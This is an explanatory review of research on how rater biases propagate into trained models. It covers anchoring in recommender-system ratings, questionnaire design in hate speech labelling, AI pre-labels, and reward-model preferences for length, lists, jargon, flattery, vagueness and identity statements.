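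Suppose that a recommender predicts 5 stars for a film that viewers would otherwise rate 3, and that w is 0.3, which is within the range of the experiments. Viewers who see the prediction give the film

0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.6 stars

The prediction is 2 stars too high, but the developer compares it with the recorded ratings and measures an error of only 5 − 3.6 = 1.4 stars. In general, the measured error is (1 − w) times the true error, so the recommender looks more accurate than it is, especially when its users are easily swayed.

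This can lead the developer to choose the wrong model. A rival model that predicts 2 stars for the same film is only 1 star off, but its error is 1.6 stars when measured against ratings of 3.6, so it appears worse than the model whose prediction raters saw.

Anchoring also distorts the comparisons between people that collaborative filtering depends on. If two viewers both give a film 3.5 stars, the recommender would record them as agreeing. But if one saw a prediction of 2 and the other a prediction of 5, their own opinions, according to the formula, would be about 4.1 and 2.9.

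The model's later error depends on which ratings the developer keeps. If the developer retrains it only on the new ratings, it predicts 3.6 stars, and its error falls from 2 stars to 0.6. The next viewers see 3.6 and give an average rating of 3.18, so retraining on their ratings cuts the error to 0.18. The error shrinks each time because viewers' own opinions make up 70% of each rating.

Old ratings slow this down. Suppose the prediction of 5 was the average of an initial batch of inflated ratings, perhaps from a seller's campaign, and each later batch is the same size. The table shows how far the prediction is from the true value of 3 after each retraining.

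| Times retrained | New ratings only | All ratings | All ratings, if nobody were anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

A model that keeps all its ratings needs six retrainings to bring the error below 0.6 stars. Without anchoring it would need three.

These errors fade because nothing renews them, but a permanent distortion in the display gives the model a lasting bias. Suppose a shop always shows a rating one star above its model's prediction to encourage sales. Even if the model retrains only on new ratings, its error settles at w ÷ (1 − w), or about 0.43 stars when w = 0.3. The display is then 1.43 stars too high, which raises ratings by 0.3 × 1.43 = 0.43 stars, and the model learns the same error again.

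The calculation also assumes that people keep rating the film. If the model had wrongly predicted 1 star instead of 5, few people would choose to watch it, so there would be few new ratings to correct the mistake. Adomavicius and colleagues treat the recommender's influence on which items people rate as a separate problem from its influence on how they rate them. Together, the two problems probably make an underestimate last longer than an overestimate.

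All of this is calculated from effects that researchers measured in single sessions. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) provides more direct evidence, because it compared recommenders using biased ratings with recommenders using unbiased ones. The bias affected the systems' predictive performance, so it did not simply average out. The table describes repeated rounds of display, rating and retraining with the same users, but the experiments have not followed a recommender through that process.

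### Evidence from working sites

Anchoring is harder to detect on a working site, which does not usually show different predictions to similar people at random. MovieLens, a film recommender whose ratings many researchers use as test data, is a typical case. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the site's displayed predictions as a possible source of anchoring, along with a legend that used to explain what each number of stars meant. Ratings showed no broad change when the site removed the legend, but this is only weak evidence about the predictions, which are specific to each film and user. MovieLens also records when a user rates a film but not when they watched it, so it is difficult to work out what the site had recommended beforehand.

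Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012), in *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, found a form of anchoring in the logs of online rating systems, where the anchor is the user's own previous rating. Users tended to give high ratings after high ones and low ratings after low ones, and the link weakened with the logarithm of the number of ratings in between. The paper compares this pattern with simulated data that had no such link. Part of the pattern could still come from the order in which sites list items, since a page of highly recommended films would produce a run of high ratings even from users with no bias. If the effect is real, a recommender trained on such ratings can reproduce it even if users never see its predictions.

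*The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) cites a randomised field experiment on MovieLens by Aridor and colleagues, in which recommendations changed what users believed about films, and those beliefs predicted what they went on to watch. This confirms outside the laboratory that the site's recommendations influence opinions. But changing users' expectations of a film is part of a recommender's purpose, and the experiment does not show how much of the change remains in the ratings they give after watching.

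Anchoring also complicates newer research that relies on such ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) uses forecasts that MovieLens users made about films they had not yet seen, and finds that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. If the predictions shown on the site pull users' ratings towards them, the recommender's measured error is too small, so this effect can't explain why people did better. But users' ratings may also be pulled towards their own earlier forecasts, which would exaggerate their advantage.

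### Correcting the ratings afterwards

A developer who has recorded the displayed predictions could try to remove their influence by solving the anchoring formula for each person's own opinion. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* tested a correction algorithm on ratings known to be biased and found this approach "very problematic", probably because anchoring differs so much between users and items.

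A correction can do harm. For example, two viewers might each rate a film 3 without a prediction, but both see a prediction of 5. One ignores it and gives 3 stars, while the other gives it a weight of 0.7 and rates the film 4.4. Their average weight is 0.35, the same as in the joke experiment. Correcting both ratings with that average turns the first into 1.9 and the second into 4.1. The mean is now correct, at 3, but each rating is 1.1 stars off, whereas before the correction one was exact and the other was off by 1.4. The correction would therefore help a site estimate the film's average rating, but wouldn't help a recommender learn each viewer's taste.

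Adomavicius and colleagues are more hopeful about a 2017 method, which assumes that people's ratings move towards earlier ratings that are close to an item's quality and away from those that are far from it. The method improved predictions somewhat. But if the same influences affected the test ratings, predicting them better does not show that the method recovered anyone's own opinion.

Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to separate users' true ratings from the recommender's contribution without a record of the displayed predictions. They use a single snapshot of a site's ratings, which they treat as the sum of the two. This requires strong assumptions, including that the recommender works from similarities between items, that users accept its suggestions with a constant probability α, and that its total influence is limited.

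Under these assumptions, the loop exaggerates the strongest patterns in the ratings, such as a widely shared liking for horror films. If s is the true strength of a pattern on a suitable scale (technically, a singular value of the table of ratings), its observed strength is

s ÷ (1 − αs²)

With α = 1, a pattern of strength 0.5 grows to 0.67, while one of strength 0.1 grows only to 0.101. The method estimates the true strengths by measuring the observed ones and inverting the equation.

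Sinha and colleagues also built a score for how much a recommender, or something similar, has influenced a set of ratings. The score is about 0.04 to 0.05 for two collections of joke ratings, 0.27 for Netflix and 0.28 to 0.38 for three versions of the MovieLens data. In a music experiment, the score is 0.11 under weak social influence and 0.15 under strong social influence, which suggests it responds to outside influence. Netflix and MovieLens have no uninfluenced ratings to check the score against. The method also assumes that each user's average rating is roughly unaffected, so it would miss a display that raised all of a user's ratings by the same amount.

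### Changing what people see

The alternative is to prevent anchoring when people give their ratings. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, compared seven ways of displaying a predicted rating for a joke and found that none removed the effect. In one part of the study, they raised or lowered real predictions by one star and measured the gap between the resulting ratings. The gap was 0.80 stars for precise numbers, 0.60 to 0.67 for displays with stars, 0.48 to 0.49 for other graphics and 0.45 for a binary display.

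Graphics may have helped partly because participants gave their own ratings as numbers. A second experiment varied how predictions were displayed and how people gave their ratings. The gap averaged 0.75 stars when both were numerical or both graphical, and 0.52 when they differed. A graphical display had no clear advantage of its own. A site could therefore reduce anchoring by about 30% by having people rate on a different kind of scale from the one it uses for predictions. Netflix did something similar when it began to show predictions as a percentage match and ask for a thumbs up or down, but Adomavicius and colleagues leave the effect of that design to future tests.

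Leaving out the predicted ratings altogether worked better. A list of recommended items without ratings had no detectable effect on how participants later rated those items, while the same kind of list with predicted ratings produced the usual bias. A site can apparently recommend items without distorting people's later ratings, as long as it doesn't show how much it expects them to like each one.

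Many sites would be reluctant to give up predicted ratings, because they help people choose. A site could show the prediction while people are choosing and hide it when they rate, but it is unclear how much this would help. In the sitcom experiment, people who saw the invented rating before the episode were anchored at least as strongly as those who saw it afterwards. They had to watch for at least 20 minutes before rating, whereas a customer might rate a film days after choosing it. Adomavicius and colleagues note that little research has tested whether the effect lasts for a day, a week or a month.

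## Text classifiers trained on labels from different questionnaire designs

For text classifiers, one randomised experiment covers every step from the labelling screen to the trained model. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had people label the same tweets on five versions of a screen, then trained a separate classifier on each set of labels. Recommender studies have mostly measured how a display shifts people's ratings, without training a new model on those ratings.

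### Five versions of one screen

Kern and colleagues drew the 3,000 tweets from an older collection of 25,000 and deliberately included many hard cases. Earlier annotators had disagreed about 64% of the chosen tweets, so the design of the labelling screen probably mattered more for these than for typical tweets. In late 2022, 917 Americans from the crowdwork site Prolific each labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and a tweet could count as both. Everyone read the same definitions. Each person used one randomly assigned version of the screen, and each tweet had three annotators per version.

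The table shows how often people applied each label, and how accurate the resulting classifiers were.

| Design | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive | Accuracy, hate speech | Accuracy, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% | 0.690 | 0.772 |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 28.2% | 58.5% | 0.681 | 0.802 |
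| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 33.5% | 54.4% | 0.701 | 0.797 |
| E: all tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% | 0.696 | 0.794 |

Design A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design in practice, because it needs the fewest clicks. They suggest that people may have ticked only one box when both applied, or that seeing the two categories side by side made people focus on the difference. Hate speech was also always listed first, and the experiment had no version with the order reversed, so it can't separate these explanations.

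Question order also affected the labels. In designs D and E, each label was rarer when its question came second, by 4.6 percentage points for offensive language and 1.7 for hate speech. Hate speech was also 1.4 points rarer in C than in B. This last gap is less certain, because Kern and colleagues report it as 5.93 times its standard error, but a simple calculation that treats every label as independent gives only about 2.

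These effects have varied between experiments. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and several of the same researchers, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about it second, a gap five times as large as the one between B and C. Putting both labels on one screen produced the most offensive-language labels in 2022 (40.0%, against 33.8% and 35.4% with two screens) but the fewest in the later experiment, so developers can't yet predict whether a single screen will raise or lower the share of these labels.

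### What the classifiers learned

For each design, Kern and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, by training it further on that design's labels for 2,250 tweets. They tested the classifiers on the other 750 tweets, using labels from all five designs, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of "yes" and "no" labels that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

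The accuracies differed by up to 0.030 for offensive language and 0.023 for hate speech, and no design was best for both. Surprisingly, classifiers did no better on test labels from their own design than on labels from other designs. A classifier that had learned the peculiarities of its design should have done better on labels from that design.

But that advantage would be small even for a classifier that had learned the bias perfectly. Suppose that 53% of people using design B call a tweet offensive, but only 46% of people using design A do. B's classifier predicts "offensive" and matches 53% of B's labels, while A's predicts "not offensive" and matches 47% of B's labels, so B's classifier has a six-point advantage. On a tweet that 90% of people call offensive under B and 83% under A, both classifiers predict "offensive", so neither has an advantage. If one tweet in five is like the first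 and the rest are like the second, the overall advantage is 1.2 points.

Balanced accuracy can hide even this. It gives the "yes" and "no" labels equal total weight, so a classifier scores best by predicting "yes" only for tweets whose chance of a "yes" label exceeds the share of "yes" labels in the test data. For offensive language under B, that share is about 59%, so the tweet with a 53% chance counts in favour of A's classifier, even on B's labels. Kern and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, which depends only on how a classifier ranks the tweets, so it would not change under a bias that made every tweet seem slightly more offensive but kept their order.

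This explanation does not work for design A's own test labels, which are almost evenly split between offensive and not offensive, because A's classifier was still the worst at predicting them. The most likely reason is that A's labels were less consistent, which made its classifier worse regardless of what else it learned. Noisy labels also seem to explain part of the results for design D. Every offensive-language classifier did worse on D's labels than on E's, and D's annotators gave those labels in the second half of a long task.

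As a second test, Kern and colleagues measured agreement between designs, both in the majority label for each tweet and in the classifiers' predictions. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The table averages their figures for pairs of designs, separating the design whose labels differed most from those of the other four.

| Pairs of designs | Agreement between labels | Agreement between predictions |
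|---|---|---|
| Offensive language: A with each other design | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Offensive language: B, C, D and E with one another | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Hate speech: E with each other design | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Hate speech: A, B, C and D with one another | 0.56 | 0.80 |

The predictions agree more across designs than the labels do, especially for hate speech, as expected if training averages out random errors across similar tweets. Design E's hate speech labels were unusual, but its classifier made much the same predictions as the others, so most of the difference in labels was probably noise. For offensive language, design A stands out more in the predictions than in the labels. Its classifier may have learned a systematic shift. For example, if people in design A ticked only "hate speech" when both labels applied, hateful tweets in particular would have lost their "offensive" label, and a classifier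 could learn that pattern from the text. But A's classifier would also disagree more with the others if its labels were just noisier.

The most direct evidence that the classifiers inherited the bias would be if the one trained on design D flagged more tweets as hate speech than the one trained on design A. Kern and colleagues did not report the share of tweets each classifier flagged, but their data and code are public, so someone else could calculate it. They also did not collect two sets of labels under the same design. Two such sets, and the classifiers trained on them, would also disagree somewhat. Without measuring that disagreement, it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement between designs comes from the design. The experiment shows that the labelling screen changes people's labels and suggests that some of the change reaches the classifier, but it does not establish how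 much, or that the predictions moved in the same direction as the labels.

*Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from people who answered a factual question about an item, such as whether a photo shows fried food, with labels from people who judged whether the item broke a rule based on those facts, such as a ban on fried food. The two questions produced different labels, and models trained on the factual ones were worse at predicting people's judgments about the rule. According to MIT's news report, such models often make harsher judgments than people would. As with the raters who received different instructions about chatbot answers, people were answering different questions, so this is more than a response bias. Still, it shows that a classifier can learn a consistent shift from the question used to collect its labels.

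### Why labels change during the task

*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a 2024 follow-up study of order effects. People became less likely to call an item hateful or offensive as they labelled more items. The decline was statistically significant but small.

One possible explanation is that annotators get tired, read less carefully and miss subtle insults. Fatigue would also fit the drop in both labels when they came second in designs D and E. A similar decline appears in surveys without offensive content. In *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024) analysed a long survey in which people rated work tasks, for instance by importance. Blocks of tasks appeared in random order, and later tasks received lower ratings on average.

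Another possibility is contrast, where a mildly rude tweet seems harmless after many offensive ones. Similarly, an annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported tending to give lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

Assimilation, the opposite of contrast, would make a tweet seem more offensive after an offensive one. If the tweets come in random order, assimilation would produce runs of similar labels but no steady decline, so it can't explain the 2024 result alone. To separate fatigue from contrast, researchers could compare people who are equally far into the task but happen to have just seen different tweets. Both groups should give similar labels if fatigue is the cause, but if contrast is, people who have just seen offensive tweets should give fewer "offensive" labels.

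The explanation matters for training because showing each annotator the tweets in a different random order largely cancels contrast and assimilation but not fatigue. Fatigue lowers the share of "offensive" labels for all tweets. In designs D and E, shuffling also can't stop fatigue from affecting the second question more than the first.

The clearest evidence for contrast comes from an experiment on product reviews in *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (2024), by Toker, Sarne and Schler. Each of the 1,640 participants did one of 17 versions of a labelling task, scoring reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). People gave lower scores overall when the task started with very positive reviews, and higher scores when it started with very negative ones. This is a contrast effect in the terms used here, because the scores moved away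 from the first reviews, though Toker and colleagues call it anchoring. Errors were also 19% larger on the first five reviews than on the last five. Fatigue alone would make the later errors larger, though 15 to 20 reviews may be too few to tire anyone.

To reduce these errors, Toker and colleagues had people first score three reviews chosen to show a range of opinions. The first was not extreme, the second was very negative and the third was close to neutral. The average error on the next 15 reviews was 0.47 points, compared with 0.54 after three random reviews and 0.58 with no warm-up. These figures leave out the error unavoidable when people can give only whole numbers. The same selection rules cut errors on hotel reviews from 0.21 to 0.16.

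Toker and colleagues did not train a sentiment classifier on the labels, so the benefit of the warm-up for a trained model is unknown. They defined a review's true score as the average score from many people who saw the reviews in random order. A classifier with enough labels collected this way would learn the same average without a warm-up, so the benefit could be small. The warm-up would help more when labels are scarce or when everyone sees the reviews in the same order.

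### Pre-labels as anchors

A pre-label can act as an anchor in the usual sense, because it suggests an answer to the very question that the annotator has to answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied this with the task in which people check emissions figures taken from company reports. Each of 2,784 participants saw ten tables, with a figure that was supposedly the work of an AI beside each one. The researchers had in fact prepared the figures by hand. They randomly varied three things:

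- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong
- whether people who rejected a figure had to type in the correct one
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus

The results come from the other seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three figures made a meaningful difference. When people had to type a correction, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer right ones. These changes roughly offset each other. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, with no difference after controlling for other factors in a statistical model. The labels still shifted towards the machine's suggestions, because rejecting one took more work.

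People's attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. More sceptical people caught more of the AI's errors but also rejected more correct figures. A developer who hires only AI enthusiasts could therefore get labels closer to the AI's output.

People caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong part of the table, but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the labelling rules to spot. Suppose a model makes errors of this last type on 20% of items and reviewers catch 31% of them. The reviewers would then correct only about 6% of the labels, so the model would appear 94% accurate when it is 80% accurate. The next model trained on these labels would learn the errors that remain in about 14% of them. Recommenders also appear more accurate than they are when developers test them on ratings that the recommenders' predictions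 have influenced.

But people who accepted a wrong suggestion were not necessarily anchored by it, since they might have made the same mistake unaided. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they could not measure how much the suggestions changed people's answers. Participants also did not accept every suggestion. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone without specialist knowledge of emissions accounting, and only 21% handled it correctly. Like Toker and colleagues, Beck and colleagues did not train a model on the resulting labels.

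*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) compared people who labelled text alone with people who saw suggestions from a language model, either GPT-4 or Llama 3.1. The 410 participants identified themes, such as vaccine hesitancy or housing, in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The suggestions significantly changed the labels, moving them towards the models' answers. Seeing suggestions did not save time, but most groups who saw them felt more confident in their work.

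Schroeder and colleagues then found that the language models scored significantly higher when tested against labels that their own suggestions had influenced. This is evidence of a biased test, but the researchers did not train a new model on the labels. The tasks had no single right answer, so some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds after seeing a plausible theme they had overlooked, but the labels were still no longer independent evidence of the models' accuracy.

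The errors that remain after people review pre-labels may be especially easy for a model to learn. Beck and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Karën Fort and Benoît Sagot in which annotators' errors were more systematic when they corrected a machine's output than when they worked from scratch. A model can average out random errors, as the hate speech classifiers apparently did, but not systematic ones, even if several people review each suggestion.

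### Newer labelling experiments

*Activating the Annotator* (2026) found that prompting annotators to draw on their own lived experience also shifts labels. Prompted annotators gave content an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in a control group. The increase was 0.28 points among people with relevant experience and 0.40 among people without it, so the prompt did more than help people with relevant experience use what they knew. With only 104 participants, the difference between the two increases could be due to chance.

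Models trained on different kinds of labels can perform differently for reasons other than response bias. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) compares models trained on labels from a standard procedure with models trained on labels that record which specific guidelines apply to each text. The second kind of label contains more information, so a difference in performance could come from the extra detail rather than from a change in how people judged the texts.

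Developers also increasingly use language models in place of human annotators. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs differed in whether the model judged hate speech and offensive language together, saw one tweet or six at a time, and had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across models and designs.

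Part of that range comes from differences between the models, but the design also mattered. Among machine designs that did not ask for confidence, the standard deviation in the share of hate speech labels was 5.1 percentage points, compared with 2.7 across the five human designs. For offensive language it was 4.6 points, compared with 3.3. The human and machine designs were not identical, so this comparison is approximate.

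Asking about both categories together lowered the share of offensive-language labels by 6.0 percentage points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among the language models. A developer who tests a labelling screen on people therefore can't assume that a language model will respond to it the same way. A classifier trained on the model's labels may inherit a shift that human annotators would not have introduced.

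Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, and they call for future work to do so. Current language models might give different results from BERT. They could learn subtler patterns in biased labels, but they already encode fairly detailed information about what counts as offensive, which might make them less dependent on the labels.

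## Reward models trained on ratings of chatbot answers

Developers tune chatbots to give answers that reward models score highly, so a bias in the ratings used to train a reward model could affect everyone who uses the chatbot. Most research covers either the raters or the finished reward models. Few experiments connect the two, so it is often unclear whether a reward model's bias came from its raters.

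### How stable the ratings are

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two public datasets. People scored chatbot answers in PRISM and how harmful requests to a chatbot were in PluriHarms, both on scales that go up to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart. They found that 19.9% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of the 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

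Some of the PRISM pairs were exact repeats, where a person scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. One rater scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 inconsistent cases of this kind. They judged that 25 were probably due to non-attitudes, 14 to preferences that people constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled opinion.

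The sorting depended largely on the content. Erratic scores for a greeting counted as non-attitudes because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. The finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude is therefore almost true by definition. The researchers also selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so they don't show how often people give an answer the same score twice.

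The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, which 100 people scored. In four of the pairs, one request was more harmful than the other, so different scores could be correct. The other three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, yet 29% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. These differences matter for a reward model mainly if most people score the same wording higher, because shifts in opposite directions largely cancel.

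Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores averaging 13 points higher than the less consistent half did. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If the more consistent raters are better judges, a model trained on everyone's scores would be too lenient.

But raters near the top of the scale may only look more consistent. Suppose two people each give scores that are randomly 10 points above or below their real opinion. Someone whose opinion is 60 gives scores of 50 or 70, so half of their pairs are 20 points apart and count as inconsistent. Someone whose opinion is 100 gives 90 or 100, because the scale ends there, and never counts as inconsistent. Removing "inconsistent" raters would then remove lenient people rather than careless ones. Some verdicts would also flip if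 the same number of raters were removed at random, since a vote of six to four can change when a few people leave. A comparison with random removal would show how much of the 18.6% is due to inconsistency.

The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention does not seem to explain everything. Raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits also explained little of the variation, so a developer couldn't easily screen out inconsistent raters in advance. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings and leave open whether filtering would improve one.

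A shift in ratings that many raters share is more likely to affect the reward model than one person's erratic scores. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could cause such a shift. Many raters work for contractors who may also assign them to review disturbing content, and the strain could change which answers they prefer, for instance in conversations about emotional problems. Checking whether raters agree would not reveal the shift, because people working under the same conditions would tend to share it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test this hypothesis but have no data.

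### How the question changes people's choices

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing an effect from the question people are asked to a trained reward model, though it used a simple driving game instead of a chatbot. A vehicle moves around a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin and gaining 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then chose between pairs of short paths. The researchers therefore knew what participants were supposed to value, which is rarely true of chatbot ratings.

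People can compare two paths in different ways even if they agree on the points. One path might collect a coin while driving away from the destination, and the other might drive straight towards it without arriving. The first has the higher total so far, but the second shows better decisions. A reward model has to assume that people use one of these standards, and it learns the wrong values if they use the other. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards a particular standard:

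- **Showing numbers.** The screen displayed each path's total or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly towards whichever measure they saw. Each group had about 40 people.
- **Training.** Participants learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised choosing by it. Both kinds of training had a significant effect, with ten people per group. In a follow-up with a different game, only the training on totals still did, perhaps because the other calculation was tiring.
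- **Rewording the question.** A control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices significantly towards the totals. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" moved them only slightly in the intended direction, and the change was not significant. Each group had nine people.

The researchers then trained reward models on each group's choices and measured how often the learned values led to near-optimal driving. Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the plain question did. The rules of the game stayed the same, so the change in wording affected what the models learned.

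The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence about people's choices. It comes from comparing performance curves by eye, with choices from nine people per group. Training people to use totals changed their choices as intended but made the learned values worse, so moving people towards a model's assumptions does not guarantee a better model. Wording effects were also hard to predict. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to favour one standard significantly moved choices towards another. A question about immediate outcomes is also arguably different from one about which path people prefer, so part of the change may not be a response bias.

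The two standards usually coincide when people rate a single chatbot answer, because there is no sequence of moves to judge. The experiment therefore shows that wording can affect a reward model, but it does not estimate how much wording affects chatbots.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that collecting chatbot ratings is a form of survey research, and also of content moderation because it determines what the chatbot may say. Raters receive instructions on what counts as good behaviour, and developers filter out disagreements or reduce them to a single label. They find that, by the standards of survey research, developers do too little to establish what the ratings measure, which population the raters represent, and how to combine and interpret their answers. They also read OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and conclude that such disclosures are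 too limited for outsiders to evaluate the results properly. They identify places where a bias could enter the data but do not measure one. The limited disclosure also makes it hard for outsiders to trace a bias in a commercial chatbot.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Research on finished reward models has looked especially at superficial features of answers. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so the researchers made controlled pairs. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, for example by turning a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that accidental effects of rewriting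 would be similar in both.

The researchers tested four reward models and three language models used as judges on 100 questions per feature. Three people also judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided which was better. The reward models were all trained on Skywork, a collection of public preference data, so the researchers could compare the models' choices with the original labels in a sample of 2,500 training examples.

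On the controlled pairs, a reward model favoured the features, with an average correlation of +0.36 between a feature and the choice. The average for people was −0.12, which indicates a slight dislike overall. The table compares the five features, and its disagreement column shows how often reward models chose a different answer from the human majority.

| Feature | Labels in the training data | New human judgments | Disagreement |
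|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | Favoured lists | Favoured lists more strongly | About 15% |
| Jargon | Slightly favoured jargon | Less favourable than the labels | Over 50% |
| Vagueness | Similar to the new judgments | Similar to the labels | Over 50% |
| Length | Similar to the new judgments | Similar to the labels | Substantial |
| Flattery | Similar to the new judgments | Similar to the labels | About 41% |

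The clearest preference that the models share with people is for lists. When only one of two answers in the training sample had a list, that answer was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. The new judges liked lists even more, and the reward models chose them about as often as people did. The models could have learned this preference from the labels, but it isn't clearly a response bias, since lists can make an answer easier to use.

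When only one answer contained jargon, the labels favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. The new judges were less favourable to jargon, perhaps because in ordinary answers it often comes with real expertise, whereas in the controlled pairs it added nothing. A reward model that learned to associate jargon with quality would then score it higher even where it was useless. The model would have acquired this bias from the training data without any rater being biased towards jargon, which is the same confounding problem as in the example of the comedies that people rated on Fridays.

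Vagueness is harder to trace to the raters. It correlated similarly with the training labels and the new judgments, yet the reward models disagreed with people about it more than half the time. They may have learned this bias through some related feature, or it may have come from the language models they were built on. The reward models chose flattering answers slightly less often than people did, so the results don't suggest that they inherited or exaggerated a bias toward flattery from the raters. They disagreed with people about which flattering answers to choose, but people were themselves almost evenly split, so the majority vote of three judges was probably unreliable.

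Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in the labels. Their comparison alone can't establish this, because a model always chooses the answer with the higher score, however small the difference. Suppose raters choose an answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when two answers are otherwise equal. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score advantage of about 0.18. A reward model that learns exactly this advantage scores the jargon version higher in every such pair, so it appears to favour jargon 100% of the time without amplifying the raters' slight preference. A fairer test would compare the model's predicted probabilities with how often raters choose each answer.

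A small advantage can still grow when developers use the reward model to tune a chatbot. In the standard theory of preference tuning, the odds that the chatbot gives one answer instead of another increase by a factor of

e^(β × difference in reward)

where a larger β allows the chatbot to move further from its original behaviour. With a reward difference of 0.18 and a β of 10, the odds increase about sixfold. A chatbot that initially gave the jargon version half the time would give it about 86% of the time after tuning. Raters' slight preference can therefore become a strong habit even if the reward model does not exaggerate it.

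The Skywork labels are also an imperfect record of raters' opinions. The collection combines several datasets, including one designed to counteract biases of this kind. Retraining the same models on deliberately biased preferences would test more clearly whether they inherit biases from their training data.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models with extra training examples. They took pairs of answers that both lacked a feature, such as jargon, added it to the losing answer, and still labelled the other answer as the winner. This teaches the model that the feature does not make an answer better. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with large improvements for vagueness and jargon, and performance on a general test of reward models hardly changed. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models had already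 chosen lists about as often as people did and flattery less often, so the extra training made them choose both too rarely. Developers therefore need human judgments to know which biases to correct and by how much.

### Statements about identity

Some biases appear only when a researcher adds information that should be irrelevant. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added short statements such as "I am a woman" or "I am a man" to the start of answers. Their reward models were trained on Reddit comments, with the comment that had more votes treated as the better one. The researchers first added different statements to copies of the same comment, then to different comments to see whether a statement could make the worse one score higher.

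The effect was very strong for a reward model based on Meta's Llama 2 and trained on a legal advice forum. The model scored a comment beginning "I am a woman" above the same comment without it 98.8% of the time, and above the same comment beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Its scores normally matched Reddit's votes about 79% of the time, but this fell to 61% when only the less popular comment began with "I am a woman". A statement about being black had a similar effect.

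To find where the bias came from, Kumar and colleagues compared reward models built on several language models. The language models had different preferences among the statements before training on the comments, but similar ones afterwards, generally favouring "I am a woman" over "I am a man" or no statement. Models trained instead on a dataset of chatbot answers from Anthropic usually scored answers with no statement highest. The bias therefore depended more on the preference data than on the original language model, which is good evidence that the reward models acquired it during training.

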